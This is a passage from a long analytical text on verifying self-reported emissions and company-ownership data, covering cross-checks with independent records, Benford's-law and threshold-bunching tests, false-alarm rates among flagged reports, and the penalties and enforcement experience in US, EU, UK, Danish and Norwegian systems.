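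Factories can limit the error by estimating the smaller release first and calculating the larger one by subtraction, as a reporting manual from Japan's Ministry of the Environment tells them to do. Suppose a factory loses 100 tonnes of a chemical, 95 to air and 5 to water. If it estimates the water release directly and is wrong by 20%, or one tonne, its figure for air is also wrong by one tonne, about 1%. If it estimates the air release first and is wrong by 5%, its figure for water is wrong by nearly 5 tonnes, almost as much as the water release itself.

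### Mercury and heat input

Peng and colleagues checked the mercury emissions that coal-fired power plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) by dividing each plant's reported mercury by the heat content of its fuel. They compared the results with published figures for advanced controls, which range from about 0.03 to 0.28 pounds of mercury per trillion Btu. At those rates, a large plant that burns 50 trillion Btu of fuel a year would release between 1.5 and 14 pounds. After 2009, some plants' reports implied rates below the published range.

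The range is wide, so the check misses many errors. If the plant released 14 pounds but reported 2, its report would pass. Carbon dioxide emissions are much easier to predict from heat input, because they don't depend on how well a filter works or how much mercury the coal contains.

Peng and colleagues list three limits of their method. A TRI report may include equipment outside the power plant, which would make the ratio too high. The reporting threshold leaves out plants with very little mercury, which raises the median. Pairing each TRI facility with one nearby plant may also fail at sites with several generating units. Of these three problems, only a wrong match can explain ratios that are too low. Gas burned at a coal plant could also lower the ratio without any misreporting, because the heat figure covers all the plant's combustion and gas contains very little mercury. The low ratios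 are therefore a good reason to inspect particular plants but not proof that they under-reported.

### When the benchmark changes

An inaccurate report can look accurate if the benchmark is wrong too. In 2015, China's statistics bureau raised its figures for national coal consumption for years going back to 2000, after an economic census found gaps in the data, especially for smaller companies. The New York Times reported that the increase was as much as 17% in some years, and about 600 million tonnes for 2012. If companies' reports had added up to 95% of the old total in a year with a 17% revision, the same reports would have added up to only 81% of the new total.

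Guan, Liu and colleagues had already shown in 2012, in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, that emissions calculated from provincial energy statistics for 2010 were 1.4 billion tonnes higher than those calculated from national statistics. Both sets of statistics were official, so a researcher who used only one would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The emission factor also changed, in the opposite direction. *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of coal from the country's main mining areas, which had an average emission factor about 40% below the international default. The paper's estimate of China's 2013 emissions was 14% lower than other inventories, even though it estimated higher energy use than the national statistics showed. A regulator that corrected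 only the coal tonnage would have moved further from the paper's emissions estimate.

### Third-party records and honesty

A cross-check can also make reports more accurate before anyone runs it, because people are less likely to lie if they know the authorities already have the answer. The best evidence comes from income tax. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters warning of a possible audit to some of the taxpayers, chosen at random.

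Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority. Auditors found that evasion was close to zero for this kind of income, but roughly 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and warning letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion to deter.

The random audits and letters show that enforcement changes what people declare. The comparison between types of income is weaker evidence about third-party reports, because nobody assigned the types at random and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. But the researchers found that having self-reported income explained much more of the evasion than personal characteristics such as age and sex. Auditors may also miss cash wages that an employer doesn't report, so the near-zero figure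 applies only to income that the third party disclosed.

The Danish results suggest that a company registry should tell companies in advance that their suppliers also report. This would probably work less well if the supplier belonged to the same corporate group, or if both companies gained from leaving a sale unreported.

### Conditions for a good cross-check

The two records need to be independent, so that an error in one doesn't cause the same error in the other. EIA (2025), in a joint report with EPA, put the power sector's 2022 emissions at 1,539 million tonnes by its own method and 1,545 million by EPA's, a difference of 0.4%. But EPA's inventory uses EIA's figures for fuel consumption, and EIA uses EPA's emission factors. Although the agencies argue that this sharing does not bias either estimate, it makes their agreement less informative. If the fuel statistics missed 5% of the coal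 burned, both totals would be too low and still match.

The records and the report must also cover the same sites and equipment. If a supplier's invoices cover two boilers and the emissions report covers one, an honest company will appear to be underreporting. Matching records can take a lot of work even within one government. EPA publishes a table that links its generating units to EIA's, because the two agencies identify the same units differently. *A System for Standardizing and Combining U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Emissions* (Young, Ingwersen and colleagues, 2022) describes software that combines several EPA databases. Removing double-counted emissions cut the combined carbon dioxide figure roughly in half.

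Finally, the two records must measure quantities that are tightly linked physically. A tonne of carbon in coal produces a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, but the mercury released per unit of heat can vary ninefold even among plants with advanced controls. Electricity use is also a loose guide to the number of chips in a data center, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. A loose link can still expose gross errors. In one of the National Research Council's examples, a factory mistakenly reports the total weight of its wastewater instead of the weight of the solvent in it. The mistake would be obvious from its purchase records, because the reported release would be far more than all the solvent it had bought.

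## Statistical tests for false or mistaken reports

Many entries can't be cross-checked because there is no second record. Officials can still search the reports themselves for patterns that careful, honest reporting would rarely produce. One analyst can run such tests on a whole registry, but an odd pattern usually has several possible causes.

### Benford's law

In many large collections of numbers, about 30% of the entries begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938. Benford's law gives the share of numbers whose first digit is d:

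P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth is one reason more figures begin with 1 than with any other digit. If a factory's emissions grow by 5% a year, they take about 14 years to rise from 100 to 200 tonnes, but only about two to rise from 900 to 1,000. The rise from 100 to 1,000 takes 47 years, so the figure begins with 1 for 30% of that time.

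Benford's law works best for numbers that span several powers of ten and have no fixed limits. *First digit law from Laplace transform* (2019) lists telephone numbers, birthdays and accounts with a fixed minimum or maximum among the exceptions. A reporting threshold can also make the law a poor fit. If most sites in the GHGRP emitted between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes, hardly any reports would begin with 1, even if every site reported honestly. TRI releases fit the law better because a reported release can be as small as a pound.

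The economist Hal Varian suggested in 1972 that the law could help detect fraud. People who invent figures tend to use the nine first digits about equally often, as *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) explains. An analyst therefore counts the first digits and compares each share with the expected one. Chance alone moves a share p, in a set of N reports, by a typical amount of:

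√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

Suppose 270 of 1,000 reported figures begin with 1, when Benford's law predicts 301. The typical chance error is 1.45 percentage points. The gap of 3.1 points is about twice that, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 100 figures, the same gap could easily arise by chance. With 100,000, even a gap of half a point would be statistically significant, although it might have no practical importance. The test needs a set of figures, so it can't show that any single report is false.

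### Four studies of US pollution reports

*Detecting Evidence Of Non-Compliance In Self-Reported Pollution Emissions Data* (Dumas and Devine, 2000) proposed that environmental regulators borrow the test from accounting firms, which were adopting it to detect financial fraud. The paper demonstrated the test on air pollution data from North Carolina.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, applied a statistical test to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Reported TRI emissions had fallen by 48% during the 1990s. According to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023), De Marchi and Hamilton also compared readings for 12 chemicals from more than 5,000 EPA air monitors with the reports of plants within 50 kilometers. The monitors did not always show the large falls that the plants had reported.

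That mismatch is only moderate evidence of misreporting, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources. If plants cause a fifth of the pollution at a monitor and actually halve their emissions, the reading falls by only 10%.

De Marchi and Hamilton then compared the first digits of the monitor readings with those of the plants' reports. Where low first digits were the most common in the readings, they expected the same pattern in the reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow it, so De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not estimating these emissions accurately. This is a weaker claim than an accusation of fraud, since rounding estimates to convenient numbers would also distort the digits.

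In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law to compare lead reports from before and after a 2001 EPA rule, and found that the later reports were significantly more accurate. This surprised them because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty had apparently both fallen. They suggest that companies had invested in better systems to meet the rule's requirements, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. But the rule also cut the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds, which brought in smaller sources. A wider range of sizes tends to fit Benford's law better even if nobody reports more carefully, so the new reporters could account for some of the improvement.

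The most recent of the four studies, *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (Osiecki and colleagues, 2024), examined total releases at 7,684 TRI sites in areas that had had flood disasters and concluded that the data contained no widespread errors or manipulation. The shares of first digits differed from Benford's Law by an average of 0.35 percentage points. On the usual scale, anything below 0.6 points counts as close conformity. (The paper misprints this limit as 0.06 points, which its own result would exceed.)

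This result is consistent with the earlier finding about lead and nitric acid, because Osiecki and colleagues added up all of a site's chemicals before counting the digits. If a chemical accounts for 3% of the numbers in a data set, and its share of first-digit 1s is off by 10 percentage points, the overall share shifts by only 0.3 points. Adding chemicals together at each site can hide the problem even more. Mixing also produces conformity by itself, because combined samples from many randomly chosen distributions converge to Benford's law even if the separate distributions don't follow it, as the mathematician Theodore Hill proved. A regulator looking for problems should therefore test each chemical separately, as long as it has enough reports.

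### False figures that pass the test

Benford's law holds whatever the unit of measurement. *Notes on scale-invariance and base-invariance for Benford's Law* (2013) explains that if a long list of distances in miles follows the law, so does the same list in kilometers. For the same reason, the law still holds if every company reports half of its true emissions. The halved figures that begin with 1 are those that began with 2 or 3 before halving. These made up 17.6% + 12.5% = 30.1% of the list, which is the share the law predicts for figures beginning with 1.

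Passing the test is therefore no evidence against errors that change every report by the same factor, which matter most for a national total. Landfills that all understated their methane fourfold would pass, as would power stations that all used the same faulty emission factor. The test is better at detecting invented or heavily rounded numbers.

### Too many results at the limit

When a legal limit applies to the reported value, an analyst can check whether reports bunch just inside it, as most of the auditors' particulate readings did in Gujarat. Bunching is easier to interpret if the limit is not a round number.

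Around 50,000 US water systems test for lead and report a level that 90% of their samples do not exceed. A system must continue frequent testing if this level is above 0.005 milligrams per liter, and must also notify the public and take costly corrective steps if it is above 0.015. Before 2016, about 3% of medium-sized systems and 0.5% of small ones reported a level rounded exactly to a federal threshold, according to UMass Amherst's *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*. Most of the cases among small systems were in Alabama.

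A system with a true level of 0.0154 might report 0.015 because its operator always rounds to three decimal places, or because the operator wants to avoid the corrective steps. Older bunching tests can't distinguish between these reasons, since they assume that honest results would form a smooth curve. *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* (Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) developed a method that allows for rounding, and still found more results at the thresholds than chance was likely to produce.

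The excess almost disappeared after the lead crisis in Flint, Michigan, prompted a state of emergency in 2016. There was no obvious reason for ordinary rounding habits to change then, so the timing supports the suspicion of manipulation. But EPA also issued new sampling guidance, and the researchers do not allege deliberate fraud.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

A company may also behave differently when nobody is measuring. Many US air monitors run only one day in three, six or 12, on a schedule that EPA has published. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared fine particle pollution on days when the monitors were on and off, using estimates based partly on satellite data. From 2014 to 2020, pollution near the one-in-three-day monitors was about 9% higher on days when they were off. Near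 monitors that were supposed to run every day, it was about 4% higher when they were off. The result for one-in-six-day monitors was inconclusive.

Lower pollution on weekends can't explain the 9% gap, because a monitor that runs every third day covers each day of the week equally often. The 4% gap is harder to interpret, because a daily monitor stops running only when something unusual happens, and a heat wave or wildfire might both shut it down and pollute the air.

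The inspectors also tested each site separately. Pollution was significantly worse on days off at 151 of the 423 intermittent sites, but at only 22 of the 609 daily ones. At the conventional 5% significance level, chance would produce about 11 such results among the intermittent sites and 15 among the daily ones. The daily count is therefore close to chance, while the intermittent count is far above it.

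The pollution estimates have a weakness because they also used the monitors' readings. If satellite-based estimates tend to be higher than monitor readings, the estimate could rise on a day without a reading even if the air stayed the same. An earlier study, *Unwatched Pollution*, found a smaller gap of 1.6% near monitors that sample every sixth day. The gap exceeded 7% when a county was close to breaking the federal air standard, was almost zero when its air had recently been good, and disappeared after an agency permanently closed a monitor. Measurement error alone would be unlikely to follow the incentives so closely.

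The monitors belong to state and local agencies and measure the surrounding air, so these results do not show which company polluted more on unmonitored days. An agency could also have switched off a monitor when it expected a bad day. The inspectors found no evidence of malicious behavior at any particular site. They recommended that EPA stop circulating the schedule widely and regularly screen monitors for such gaps, and EPA agreed. Plants in Gujarat that knew their audit dates had a similar opportunity.

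### Outliers in the UK ownership register

Ownership entries have few digits to test, but an analyst can look for companies and people that differ sharply from the rest. Jofre and Knobel did this with the PSC register as it stood on 7 June 2024. They removed dissolved companies and expired entries, merged duplicate records, and were left with about 5.2 million people and 6.1 million companies and other entities.

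Most of the register looked simple. Of the people listed, 88% had a stake in only one entity, and the most common size of stake was 75–100%. This made the exceptions easier to see:

- About 1.2 million entities, or 20%, listed no individual owner. Of these, 93% had no ownership record at all, and the rest named only other companies.
- One person was the registered owner of 1,296 entities, and four others had between 654 and 1,064 each.
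- One company listed 41 people, each with 25–50% of the votes.

The last entry is impossible if the votes are separate, since 41 people with at least 25% each would hold more than 1,000% between them. But it is probably not a sign of crime, because the company appears to be one that residents use to manage their building. If 41 residents had one vote each, each would hold about 2.4%, and the company should have reported that it had no PSC.

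The other outliers may also have innocent explanations. The person with 1,296 entities has links to an agent that sells ready-made companies. A company can lawfully have no PSC, so the 20% is not an error rate.

The data also limited what Jofre and Knobel could test. The register gives stakes only in broad bands, so two owners who each report 25–50% could hold 50% each, or 30% and 45%. Shareholder lists might show which, but they are separate and unstructured. An automatic check that rejected totals above 100% would also need exceptions, because people who have agreed to vote together must each report their combined votes. A hidden owner who used one nominee for one company wouldn't appear as an outlier, because the record would look like those of millions of honest owners.

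### A false alarm in Portland

EPA screens TRI reports for large changes from the previous year. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*, the agency may also query plants that report identical amounts in successive years, or that hold large quantities of a chemical that evaporates easily but report releasing almost none of it to the air. It also contacts plants that have stopped reporting.

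A Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds to the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 in 2017, an increase that should have stood out. Some forms of chromium cause cancer, and when ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, mapped cancer risks from industrial air pollution, its first results placed the area around the factory among the worst in the country.

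The increase had not happened. From 2016, Boeing had counted all the chromium materials it bought, without subtracting what stayed on its aircraft or in its pollution filters. ProPublica worked this out from records held by Oregon's environmental regulator, which requires plants to show their calculations. Boeing then confirmed that it had over-reported. EPA's screening had flagged the figures, but when staff asked about them, the factory said they were accurate, and EPA apparently did not pursue the matter.

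ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that seemed to create the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that responded, 29% found errors in their reports. That rate doesn't apply to TRI as a whole, because a list of the highest figures will contain an unusual number of overstatements. Some companies may also have lowered accurate figures to avoid bad publicity. But some of the 71% that confirmed their figures may have been wrong, as Boeing was when it answered EPA.

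### Companies that correct their own figures

Large companies often publish emissions estimates voluntarily and revise them later. *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025) describes a comparison of successive reports by 724 companies in the S&P 500 stock index from 2010 to 2024. The companies had later changed 58% of the estimates, usually upward. An earlier version of the research, *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, put the share at 59% and found that understated emissions totaled more than twice the overstated emissions. Outside assurance and changes in measurement method did not explain which estimates companies revised.

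These revisions are good evidence that first estimates tend to be too low, but the 58% is a poor measure of how often they are seriously wrong. It counts small corrections along with large ones. It also misses errors that nobody found, so a company that never rechecks its figures would appear to have made none.

Some companies may also revise past figures to make themselves look better. *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?* (Gipper, Sampson and Shi, 2025) found that companies that had bought or sold businesses applied the accounting rules selectively when they restated past emissions, which improved their reported trends. For example, a company whose emissions fell from 100,000 to 90,000 tonnes can claim a cut of 10%. If it raises the earlier figure to 110,000, the cut becomes 18%.

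### Why most flagged reports are not false

Even a good test produces many false alarms if false reports are rare. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 reports, of which 2% are false, and a test flags 80% of the false reports and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other reports | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All reports | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

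Only 160 of the 650 flags, about a quarter, are correct. Catching every false report would raise that share only to 29%, because most flags would still fall on the other reports, which are far more numerous. Cutting the percentage of those other reports that are wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to 62%. If 20% of reports were false instead of 2%, 80% of the original test's flags would be correct.

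A regulator that fined every company the test flagged would therefore punish about three innocent companies for every guilty one. But the test is very useful for choosing whom to audit. If officials can do 650 audits, they will find about 160 false reports by following the flags and about 13 by choosing at random. Auditors have to check the company's calculations and supporting records, since the Boeing case shows that a company's assurance is poor evidence.

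A second test could narrow the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about 152 reports would fail both tests, and 128 of them would be false. But 72 of the 200 false reports would go undetected, up from 40. Two tests that check for the same thing would help much less, because a company with unusual but accurate figures would tend to fail both.

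Officials also need to audit some unflagged reports, because companies can learn what triggers a flag and because a real regulator would have to measure the catch rate, which is 80% in the example. Measuring it takes many audits when false reports are rare. In the example, 500 audits of unflagged reports would find about two false ones.

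## Penalties in law and enforcement in practice

An audit that confirms a report is false corrects one entry. It discourages other companies from filing false reports only if the offender loses something as a result and the others expect the same treatment.

### When honesty is cheaper

A company that cares only about money will report honestly if:

probability of detection and punishment × penalty > gain from a false report

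The left side is the expected penalty. Suppose an operator saves €3 million by leaving 50,000 tonnes out of its EU ETS report. If the authorities catch and punish one such operator in ten, the penalty, including any repayment, must exceed €30 million for the expected penalty to exceed the saving. An authority that detects 40% of false reports but punishes only a quarter of those it detects also punishes one in ten overall.

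In a permit market, the gain from hiding a tonne is the price of an allowance. If operators caught hiding emissions must buy the missing allowances and also pay a fine, honesty is cheaper when:

fine per tonne > allowance price × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the probability of detection and punishment.

| p | Fine needed per hidden tonne, allowance at €60 | Fine needed, allowance at €100 |
|---|---|---|
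| 50% | €60 | €100 |
| 25% | €180 | €300 |
| 10% | €540 | €900 |
| 5% | €1,140 | €1,900 |

A company that hides a tonne of emissions saves the price of an allowance, so a fixed fine deters less as that price rises. The saving is the same for a plant that could cut its emissions cheaply as for one that couldn't, because both face the same price. Widespread cheating slightly reduces the incentive to cheat, because companies that hide emissions need fewer allowances, which lowers the price.

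Larger understatements are usually easier to detect. Comparing fuel records with stack monitors at US coal plants would catch about 95% of plants that under-reported their stack emissions by 20%, but only about one in seven that under-reported by 5%. Suppose an authority could check its operators equally well, and made everyone it caught pay a €100 fine for each hidden tonne plus €60 for the missing allowance. Hiding a tonne would then cost an average of €152 in the first case and €23 in the second. Because hiding a tonne saves the company the €60 allowance, only the smaller fraud would be profitable, and a company that knew the check's margin of error could keep its understatement within it.

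### A discount for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement and found two advantages. Enforcement costs less because officials don't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people bear less risk because their penalty is certain.

Lower fines for companies that report their own violations need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a company that has broken a reporting rule faces a 10% chance of a €100,000 fine, or €10,000 on average. If the regulator fines companies €9,900 when they report themselves, they have a reason to do so, and breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before. If the fine is €100,000 either way, a company that finds an error in last year's report does better, on average, by not disclosing it.

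The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely. If the chance of detection is 1%, admitting a false report must cost less than €1,000. But if the pardon is free, a company could file a low figure and correct it only when it hears that an inspector is coming. The discount should therefore end once the regulator starts asking questions.

Penalty discounts for self-reporting work best for mistakes that saved the company little. If reporting a mistake means paying back €3 million, a company with a 10% chance of detection won't report it, even if the regulator waives the €100,000 fine. Discounts also can't prompt companies to report errors they don't know about, such as those a landfill operator makes by using a permitted but inaccurate method.

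### Maximum penalties

The table gives the main penalties in each system. The US figures come from eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*.

| Failure | Maximum penalty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GHGRP, reporting violation | $124,426 in court, $59,114 if EPA imposes it | Each day |
| TRI, reporting violation | $71,545 | Each violation, each day |
| EU ETS, allowances not surrendered | €100, adjusted for inflation | Each tonne |
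| EU ETS, faulty report | Set by each country | Varies |
| UK company register, including PSC entries, knowingly false filing | Two years in prison and a fine | Each offence |
| UK company register, no identity check | £2,000 fine from Companies House | Each case |
| Register of Overseas Entities, not registering | Court fine plus £2,500 a day | Each day |

When EPA imposes a greenhouse gas penalty itself, the total for a case is normally limited to $472,901, which is eight days of penalties at the maximum daily rate. The limit is the same even if a report is years late, unless the government goes to court or EPA and the Justice Department agree to lift it.

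A daily penalty also ignores how much a company left out, so hiding ten tonnes for a year carries the same maximum as hiding a million. The US rules on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate, do take quantity into account. EPA's *In re Oldach Associates, LLC* (2025), a settlement with a Puerto Rican importer, notes that every kilogram imported in breach of those rules is a separate violation.

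The ETS penalty is also proportional to the shortfall, and an operator that pays it must still surrender the missing allowances. But the penalty doesn't apply to most false reports. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German sugar producer Nordzucker, that it does not cover an operator that surrendered enough allowances to match its verified report, even if the authority later finds that the report was too low. National fines apply instead. A national fine of €500,000 for hiding 50,000 tonnes would come to €10 a tonne. If the operator also had to surrender the missing allowances, at a price of €60 each, the fine would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 86%.

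Spotlight on Corruption reports that fines for missing identity checks are capped at £2,000, which is also a small sum for anyone hiding valuable assets. Prosecution or disqualification as a director is a greater threat to them.

### US settlements over missing reports

In March 2023, EPA announced what it called landmark settlements with three HFC importers that had failed to report to the GHGRP (EPA, 2023). Harp USA paid $275,000, the IGas Companies $382,473 and Artsen Chemical America $247,601. Artsen had allegedly sent no reports for 2016 to 2020 (Climate Case Chart, *In re Artsen Chemical America, LLC*, 2023), so it paid about $49,500 per missing report. Artsen's whole settlement equals about two days of penalties at the current court maximum. Later that year, another importer, Waysmos USA, agreed to pay $209,000 for failing to file on time (Climate Case Chart, *In re Waysmos USA, Inc*,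 2023).

By September 2025, EPA's *Enforcement of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* listed 14 notices of violation and six settlements, all with HFC importers. The Oldach settlement brings the number of settlements to at least seven. Because the list covers only importers, it can't show how often EPA penalizes a factory for understating its emissions.

Importers are relatively easy to bring cases against, because customs records show what they brought into the country and EPA needs to prove only that no report arrived by the deadline. To prove that a factory filed a false figure, EPA has to establish the true one, and to prove that the factory lied, it also has to establish what the managers knew. EPA may also not pursue a wrong TRI report even after its screening flags it, as apparently happened with the Boeing factory in Portland.

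### British warnings and penalties

Companies House can impose some fines without going to court. The table gives its figures for the overseas register to 31 March 2026. The last row covers a pilot on companies' annual confirmation statements, which ran from February to November 2025.

| Failure | Warnings | Penalty notices | Notices per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas owner not registered | 5,290 | 445 | 8 |
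| Overseas owner's entry not updated | 3,670 | 111 | 3 |
| Confirmation statement missing | 1,354 | About 890 | 66 |

The 445 notices for failing to register totaled £23 million, or about £52,000 each, and those for failing to update totaled £555,000, or £5,000 each. These are the amounts demanded, not collected. Companies House describes unpaid penalties as a priority. It can ask a court to place a charge on the property if the owner doesn't pay, which helps when the owner has no other assets in Britain.

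Companies House has reversed, waived or written off 144 of the 445 notices, nearly a third, but not all of them had been issued in error. It reversed notices that should never have gone out, for example because the owner was outside the law's scope. It waived notices after successful appeals, and wrote off notices that were correct when issued but became moot when the owner registered or dissolved. Companies House has since begun checking foreign company registries before it acts and sending notices by tracked delivery, which suggests that it had trouble finding the right owner at the right address.

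The chance of a penalty for an overseas owner that ignored a warning could be much higher than 8%. Many of the 5,290 owners warned may have registered afterwards, and some may not have had to register at all. The warnings outnumber the 3,400 to 4,900 owners that Advani and colleagues estimated were unlawfully missing in August 2023.

For the confirmation statement pilot, Companies House chose companies that had repeatedly failed to file. Two-thirds later received a penalty, so at most a third could have filed in response to the warning alone. But about 890 penalties is very few for a register of 5.5 million companies, and Companies House has not yet reviewed whether the penalties worked.

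All these penalties are for missing or outdated filings. A registry can tell that a filing is late because the deadline has passed, but a false filing submitted on time looks like any other.

### The conviction of Kevin Brewer

Kevin Brewer, who set up companies for clients, wanted to show how easily anyone could put false details on the UK register. In 2013 he registered John Vincent Cable Services Ltd, named Vince Cable, then the business minister, as a director and shareholder, and wrote to tell Cable. In 2016 he registered Cleverly Clogs Ltd in the names of another minister, a member of parliament and an imaginary Israeli, according to Irish Legal News' *Backlash after man becomes first person convicted under laws he wanted enforced*. He again told the politicians, as well as the press.

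Brewer pleaded guilty to filing false information. In March 2018 a court fined him £1,602 and ordered him to pay £10,462.50 in costs and a £160 surcharge. The government called this "what is thought to be the first-ever conviction of its kind" in a press release quoted in Tax Research UK's *Companies House is a national disgrace* (2018). The offence had been in force since 2009. Courts had often convicted directors of filing late, according to Kingsley Napley's *Falling Foul of False Filings* (2018), but apparently never of filing false information.

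Critics called the case a farce. Stubley (2018), in *Companies House lambasted for trumpeting conviction of fraud whistleblower Kevin Brewer*, contrasts it with that of a company whose listed director was named "The Chicken Thief" in Italian and gave his occupation as "fraudster". In October 2017 the business department confirmed that it had taken no action against the people responsible. Companies House replied that Brewer had set up the second company despite its warning that the offence was serious.

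That is a fair reason to prosecute a repeat offender, but the case is poor evidence that the law deterred anyone else, because Brewer told the authorities what he had done. Nobody knows how many other false filings there have been since 2009, but if there were 10,000 and his was the only conviction, the expected penalty for each would have been about £1.20, a tenth of the £12 fee for registering a company. The case may also have discouraged others from reporting weaknesses in the register, which is the opposite of what Kaplow and Shavell's model supports.

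The head of the Insolvency Service, quoted by Companies House, says that the 2023 Act gives his agency more than 100 offences to use. In the year to March 2026, Companies House referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service or shared intelligence on them, and the Insolvency Service opened 19 investigations as a result. One investigation led the High Court to close five companies that had no genuine business but had filed false accounts, some of them forged, showing turnovers of up to £642 million. The companies had named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge. Investigators could check that claim with the accountants, an option they lack in most ownership cases.

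### Sanctions without a court

The block on selling is a strong remedy for nonfiling but a weak one for false filing, because it ends when the owner files, and a false name may end it as effectively as a true one. Its effect on nonfilers also depends on when they plan to sell. It matters far more than an average penalty of £52,000 to an unregistered overseas owner trying to sell a £2 million house, but it has almost no effect at first on one who plans to keep the house for 20 years.

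Striking a company off the register dissolves it, and any property it still owns passes to the Crown. That is a severe loss for a company with a factory or a bank balance, but an empty shell has no property to lose, and whoever controls it can register another. Many of the 920 companies that Companies House put on the path to fast strike-off were probably shells.

Companies House also adds public notes to the overseas register. By March 2026 it had marked 339 owners that appeared to have dissolved or otherwise ceased to exist in their home jurisdictions. A note takes little effort to add and can warn a lender or buyer before anyone has proved an offence. It has no effect on a company whose trading partners never check the register, and a mistaken note could harm an honest company.

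### An experiment with Norwegian importers

The best direct evidence on inspections and self-reports comes from an experiment by Norway's environmental agency, described in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012). The experiment involved about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. The agency had hardly enforced its rules on hazardous substances in these goods before 2007, so it knew little about who was breaking them and chose which firms to check at random.

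Between 2008 and 2010 it carried out 534 audits. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form itself and mailed it back. Officials then judged from each form whether the firm had broken a rule. They found violations at 54% of the firms they visited but at only 30% of those that audited themselves. Since chance decided which firms got a visit, the true rates should have been about the same, which means that self-audits missed around 44% of the violating firms. (The paper says that self-audits found violations in 80% fewer firms, but it is the visits that found them in 80% more.)

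Some of the violations missing from the self-reports were probably honest oversights, because an inspector may recognize a problem that the firm doesn't know about. The experiment therefore measures how much self-reports miss but doesn't show how often firms lie.

The agency also audited many firms the following year. It found violations at 41% of firms that had not had an audit the year before and at 26% of those that had. A visit lowered the rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12. But nearly four in five audits were self-audits, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from firms learning how to fill in the form. Telle found a similar effect after allowing for the type of the second audit, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that this learning explains all of the improvement.

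A letter announcing more frequent audits had no detectable effect. Officials found violations at 41% of the firms that received it and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telle suggests that firms expected only a warning the first time the agency caught them. If so, the expected penalty for a first offence was close to zero even with more frequent audits. Firms would have had a reason to comply only after an audit, which is when most of the improvement occurred.

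The Danish tax experiment, in which letters did raise declared income, is consistent with this explanation. The Danish letters gave the chance of an audit as 50% or 100%, while the Norwegian letter gave no probability. A Danish taxpayer caught under-declaring would also have had to pay at least the missing tax.

### How much help and reminders can do

Inspectors also explain the rules, so the Norwegian firms may have improved because they understood the rules better, not because they feared a second visit. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If most of the improvement came from learning the rules, a regulator could get some of the same benefit from clear guidance at much lower cost.

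British experience with identity checks offers some support for this view. About 15,000 people had verified their identities by June 2025 and more than a million by November 2025, before the checks became compulsory. Companies House attributes the increase to targeted campaigns. By March 2026 it had also sent two million reminder emails ahead of companies' deadlines. According to Salvador's figures, compliance with the requirements tied to confirmation statements had reached 88.1% by 11 November 2026, a week before the transition year ended.

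But everyone knew that the checks would soon be compulsory, and Companies House had no comparison group without reminders. The figures show that most companies will comply with a simple duty when told about it, but not how many would have complied if there had been no penalty. They also give little evidence about how people with a reason to hide would behave.

In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) found that minor violations by Norwegian polluters were widespread where enforcement was lax, and that serious ones were less common where sanctions were credible. They were examining a similar argument, that serious violations seemed uncommon even though inspections were less than yearly and fines were rare, which suggested that firms obeyed without much threat. The pattern they found fits deterrence, though serious violations might also be rarer because managers think they are wrong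 or because neighbors notice them.

Other studies find that enforcement changes behavior, but they concern pollution rather than the accuracy of reports. *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) found that credible enforcement led plants to go further beyond what the law required. An earlier Norwegian study by Telle found that a higher probability of inspection was associated with fewer violations but higher emissions.

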